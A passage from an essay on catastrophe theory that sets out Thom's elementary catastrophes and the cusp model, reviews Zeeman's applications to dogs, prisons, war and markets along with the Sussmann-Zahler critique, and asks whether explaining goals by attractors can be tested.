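The mathematics is on much firmer ground. It concerns gradient systems, whose attractors are the minima of a potential V. Thom asked how minima appear and disappear as the parameters of V change in typical systems, meaning those whose pattern survives any small change to V. With up to four parameters there are seven ways, called the elementary catastrophes. Bernard Malgrange and John Mather supplied the rigorous proof. Zeeman, in *Catastrophe Theory*, a 1976 article for Scientific American, lists them:

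| Catastrophe | Parameters | V |
|---|---|---|
| Fold | 1 | x³/3 − ax |
| Cusp | 2 | x⁴/4 − ax − bx²/2 |
| Swallowtail | 3 | x⁵/5 − ax − bx²/2 − cx³/3 |
| Butterfly | 4 | x⁶/6 − ax − bx²/2 − cx³/3 − dx⁴/4 |
| Hyperbolic umbilic | 3 | x³ + y³ + ax + by + cxy |
| Elliptic umbilic | 3 | x³ − xy² + ax + by + cx² + cy² |
| Parabolic umbilic | 4 | x²y + y⁴ + ax + by + cx² + dy² |

A real system may have thousands of state variables, but near a catastrophe a smooth change of variables reduces V to one of these forms plus or minus the squares of the remaining variables. At most two of the new variables therefore affect how equilibria appear or disappear.

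With one parameter, the fold is the only typical catastrophe. In the system dx/dt = ax − x³, two attractors merge at 0 as a falls to zero, but adding any small constant to the velocity replaces this merger with a fold and a separate attractor that survives.

### The cusp

Most applications used the cusp, whose law of motion is

dx/dt = a + bx − x³.

With b = 1, this is the double well with a steady push a. The fixed points satisfy a = x³ − bx. An attractor meets the unstable state when the slope of the velocity is also zero, which gives 3x² = b. Substituting x = ±√(b/3) into the first equation and squaring gives

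27a² = 4b³.

Plotted with a and b as axes, this equation gives two curves that meet in a sharp point at a = b = 0. There are two attractors between the curves and only one outside them. At b = 1 the curves lie at a = ±0.385, the folds of the double well, and at b = 4 they lie at a = ±3.08. If b is zero or negative, there is only one attractor, whatever the value of a.

Zeeman lists five signs of a cusp: two kinds of behaviour, sudden jumps between them, hysteresis, a middle range that the system avoids, and divergence, in which nearly identical histories lead to opposite results. For example, if b rises slowly from −1 to 1, a system with a = 0.01 ends near 1 and a system with a = −0.01 ends near −1.

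The state can also cross from one side to the other without jumping. If b stays at 1 while a rises from −0.5 to 0.5, x jumps from −0.58 to 1.15 on the way. But if b first falls to −1, x passes smoothly through 0 as a rises, and b can then return to 1. Similarly, a liquid can become a gas without boiling if the temperature and pressure follow a path around the critical point.

### Dogs and prisons

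Zeeman's best-known example is a dog that may attack or flee. He took from the ethologist Konrad Lorenz the idea that an observer can read a dog's rage from how far it opens its mouth or bares its teeth, and its fear from how far it flattens its ears. Behaviour runs on a scale from retreat through cowering, growling and snarling to attack. In the equation, a is roughly rage minus fear, and b increases with both. A dog that is both angry and frightened is therefore likely to attack or flee, and least likely to stay neutral. If an attacking dog becomes steadily more afraid, it suddenly runs away, and if a cowering dog becomes steadily angrier, it suddenly attacks. The two changes happen at different levels of rage and fear.

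The article reports no measurements of dogs. Zeeman called the model phenomenological and wrote that it could not yet be said to explain the behaviour. He then suggested that the mechanism was in the brain, where each stable mood must correspond to an attractor of the nerve cells that control it. He inferred these attractors from the stability of the moods and had no other evidence for them.

Zeeman did use data in his model of the 1972 disturbances at Gartree Prison. The economist Rosser (2003) reports in *The Rise and Fall of Catastrophe Theory Applications in Economics* that the model had two parameters, alienation and tension. Zeeman measured alienation as punishment plus segregation, and tension as sickness plus applications to the governor plus welfare visits. He then interpreted a scatter of points as evidence of two cusp surfaces. Rosser, who is generally sympathetic to the theory,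 thinks most of the criticism of this study is valid. It is not clear why sickness and welfare visits should count equally, or why either should measure tension.

### The attack

Raphael Zahler and Hector Sussmann attacked these applications in *Nature* in 1977. Sussmann and Zahler (1978) focused on a model of war by Zeeman and C. A. Isnard in *A critique of applied catastrophe theory in the behavioral sciences*. They argued that the model's catastrophes only restate the fact that sudden changes happen.

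In Zeeman's cusp model of war, the parameters are threat and cost, and the government follows public opinion, which splits into hawks and doves when both parameters are high. Rising threat eventually causes a sudden declaration of war, and rising cost a sudden surrender. But threat and cost have no units, so nobody can calculate when either should happen. If two similar countries respond in opposite ways, that fits the model as an example of divergence. The cusp makes negotiation inaccessible, but if a country does negotiate, Zeeman offers the butterfly catastrophe, whose two extra parameters allow a third stable option. So it is hard to think of a response that would count against the model.

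Hysteresis is not a reliable test of whether a system fits the cusp model, because the model can accommodate systems without it. Liquids ordinarily boil and condense at the same temperature, and Zeeman includes them among the cusps by adopting a rule under which the jump occurs without hysteresis. That rule has a physical justification for liquids, but in models of dogs or governments we could choose either rule after seeing the data.

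A second objection concerns the reach of Thom's theorem. As Robbin (2013), in *Thom's Catastrophe Theory and Zeeman's model of the Stock Market*, states it, the theorem applies in a neighbourhood of an equilibrium point, and it does not specify the size of the neighbourhood. Consider

dx/dt = a + bx − x³ + 0.1x⁵.

Near a = b = x = 0, this system is equivalent to the cusp. But with a = 0, any state beyond ±2.98 escapes to infinity when b = 1, and every state except 0 escapes when b exceeds 2.5. Someone who had identified the cusp from small values of b would expect two attractors above 2.5 as well. Sussmann and Zahler went further and argued that one can fit any surface to a set of points, so a local estimate can never confirm a global shape. Rosser replies that this argument would rule out every nonlinear statistical model.

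The critics also objected that many systems have no potential. In such systems, varying even one parameter can produce changes that are not on Thom's list, as when a cycle replaces the resting state of an oscillator similar to van der Pol's. Zeeman himself pointed out that the brain has cyclic attractors, such as the alpha rhythm, and that nobody yet knew the rules for jumps between them.

Zeeman defended the limit of four parameters by noting that space and time together have four dimensions. John Guckenheimer had already objected in 1973 to treating time as a parameter, because the changes of variables in Thom's theorem can mix the parameters and so need not keep earlier and later events in order. Thom answered that a catastrophe can be embedded in a larger system that includes time if a technical condition holds, but Rosser thinks the condition would be very difficult to check in practice.

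### The defence

The critics made mistakes too. Poston (1978), in *On deducing the presence of catastrophes*, notes that letters to Nature pointed out many errors and misquotations in the critics' article. He adds that they attacked a model of denaturation, in which a large molecule loses its folded shape, unaware of two later papers that had already answered their objections.

Their criticism of Zeeman's stock market model has also held up poorly. In the model, some traders buy shares priced below their true value and others follow the trend. A crash becomes possible when a large proportion of traders follow the trend. Zahler and Sussmann called the model unscientific because the trend-followers do not have rational expectations. Rosser points out that economists now commonly use models with both kinds of trader, especially since the crash of October 1987, when the American market fell 22%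 in a day.

Zeeman wrote in 1976 that only experiments would show the method's true worth, and that experiments on embryos seemed to confirm some of his predictions. Thom conceded more in 1983, agreeing that the criticism of the models' practical inadequacy was "in essence well founded", but he still valued them as a way to understand reality and classify similar situations. Boutot (1993), in *Catastrophe theory and its critics*, likewise concedes that the practical results are limited but defends the theory as a philosophy of nature. But without predictions, we have little way to tell whether a classification is correct or merely suggestive.

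### What survived

The theory works well where we can calculate V from known laws. Zeeman built a machine from a cardboard disc that turns on a pivot and has two rubber bands attached near its edge. The far end of one band is fixed, and the user moves the far end of the second. The disc turns to the angle that minimizes V, the energy in the bands. If we mark every position of the moving end at which the disc jumps, the marks form a diamond with four cusps.

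An elastic beam under compression is another example of a cusp catastrophe. It buckles upwards or downwards, and enough load makes a beam that has buckled upwards snap down. Even Zahler and Sussmann accepted that such uses in physics and engineering were possible.

The bright curve that sunlight makes on the surface of a cup of coffee is called a caustic, and it has a cusp. Zeeman reports that the physicist Michael Berry used the umbilic catastrophes to predict new results about caustics and fluid flow, and confirmed them by experiment. Light does not settle into a minimum, and maxima and minima count equally in this use of the theory, so one of the theory's best successes does not involve attractors.

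Psychologists and economists continued to fit cusps to data. Loren Cobb's methods, from 1978 onwards, use probability distributions with more than one peak. If weak noise of strength ε acts on the cusp system, the long-run probability of finding it at x is proportional to

exp[(ax + bx²/2 − x⁴/4)/ε].

With a = 0, b = 1 and ε = 0.1, x is about 12 times as likely to be near 1 as near 0. A researcher can let a and b depend on measured quantities and find the values that fit best. Fischer and Jammernegg applied Cobb's approach to American data from 1957 to 1983 and placed a cusp point at about 7% unemployment and 7% expected inflation. GEMCAT, a rival method for fitting cusps, has so many parameters that it tends to find cusps that are not there, according to the psychologist Stephen Guastello.

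Two peaks in a survey of behavior are weak evidence of two attractors. If half the dogs in a kennel always attack and the other half always flee, a survey of the kennel gives two peaks although no single dog has two stable moods. To show that one dog has two, we would have to follow it as its rage and fear change.

Rosser's 2007 paper argues that economists rejected a useful method along with its bad applications. He considers catastrophe theory appropriate when there are few variables and a genuine potential, as in some models of regional trade. *Catastrophe theory and economic modelling at the back of an envelope* gives economists a step-by-step procedure but concludes that the theory has limited relevance to them. The two positions are closer than they seem, because Rosser also recommends other methods when there is no potential or when time is one of the parameters.

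### Do the same objections apply to goals?

Flint's definition does not require a potential, and it does not depend on Thom's classification. The objection to local theorems applies only if we infer a broad basin from how a system behaves near its target. The questions about measurement and refutation apply directly, and the answers vary from case to case:

| Claim | Can we measure the state? | How do we know the basin? | What would refute the claim? |
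|---|---|---|---|
| Flint's program tends to √2 from every start | Yes, it is a number in memory | By calculation | A start of 17, which leads to −√2 |
| Zeeman's disc returns to its angle of least energy | Yes | By turning the disc and letting go | The disc stays where we put it |
| Flint's chamber of builders tends towards a house | Only coarsely | From a few imagined disturbances | The builders leave a broken wall unrepaired |
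| Each mood of a dog is an attractor | Only through its face and behaviour | Zeeman assumed it | Zeeman named no such observation |

The first claim is false as Flint stated it, but it is better than the last because it could be shown to be false. The most serious objection to explaining goals by attractors is that the explanation only restates the behaviour. If the only evidence that an animal has a certain attractor is that it keeps returning to the same behaviour, then citing the attractor does not explain why it returns.

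An attractor model can add something by predicting observations that were not used to build it. One such prediction is slower recovery near a fold. If Zeeman's model is right, an attacking dog that grows steadily more afraid should take longer and longer to resume its attack after a brief distraction, until it flees. Careful measurements showing no such increase in recovery time would count against the model.

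Even a successful test would show only that the dog has two stable moods, not what either is for. Similarly, a model with an attractor could explain why Thom's leaf faces the light again after somebody turns the pot, but not why facing the light is good for the plant. Biologists can investigate that by comparing plants that turn with plants that cannot, so the explanation Thom called unverifiable is easier to test than his own.
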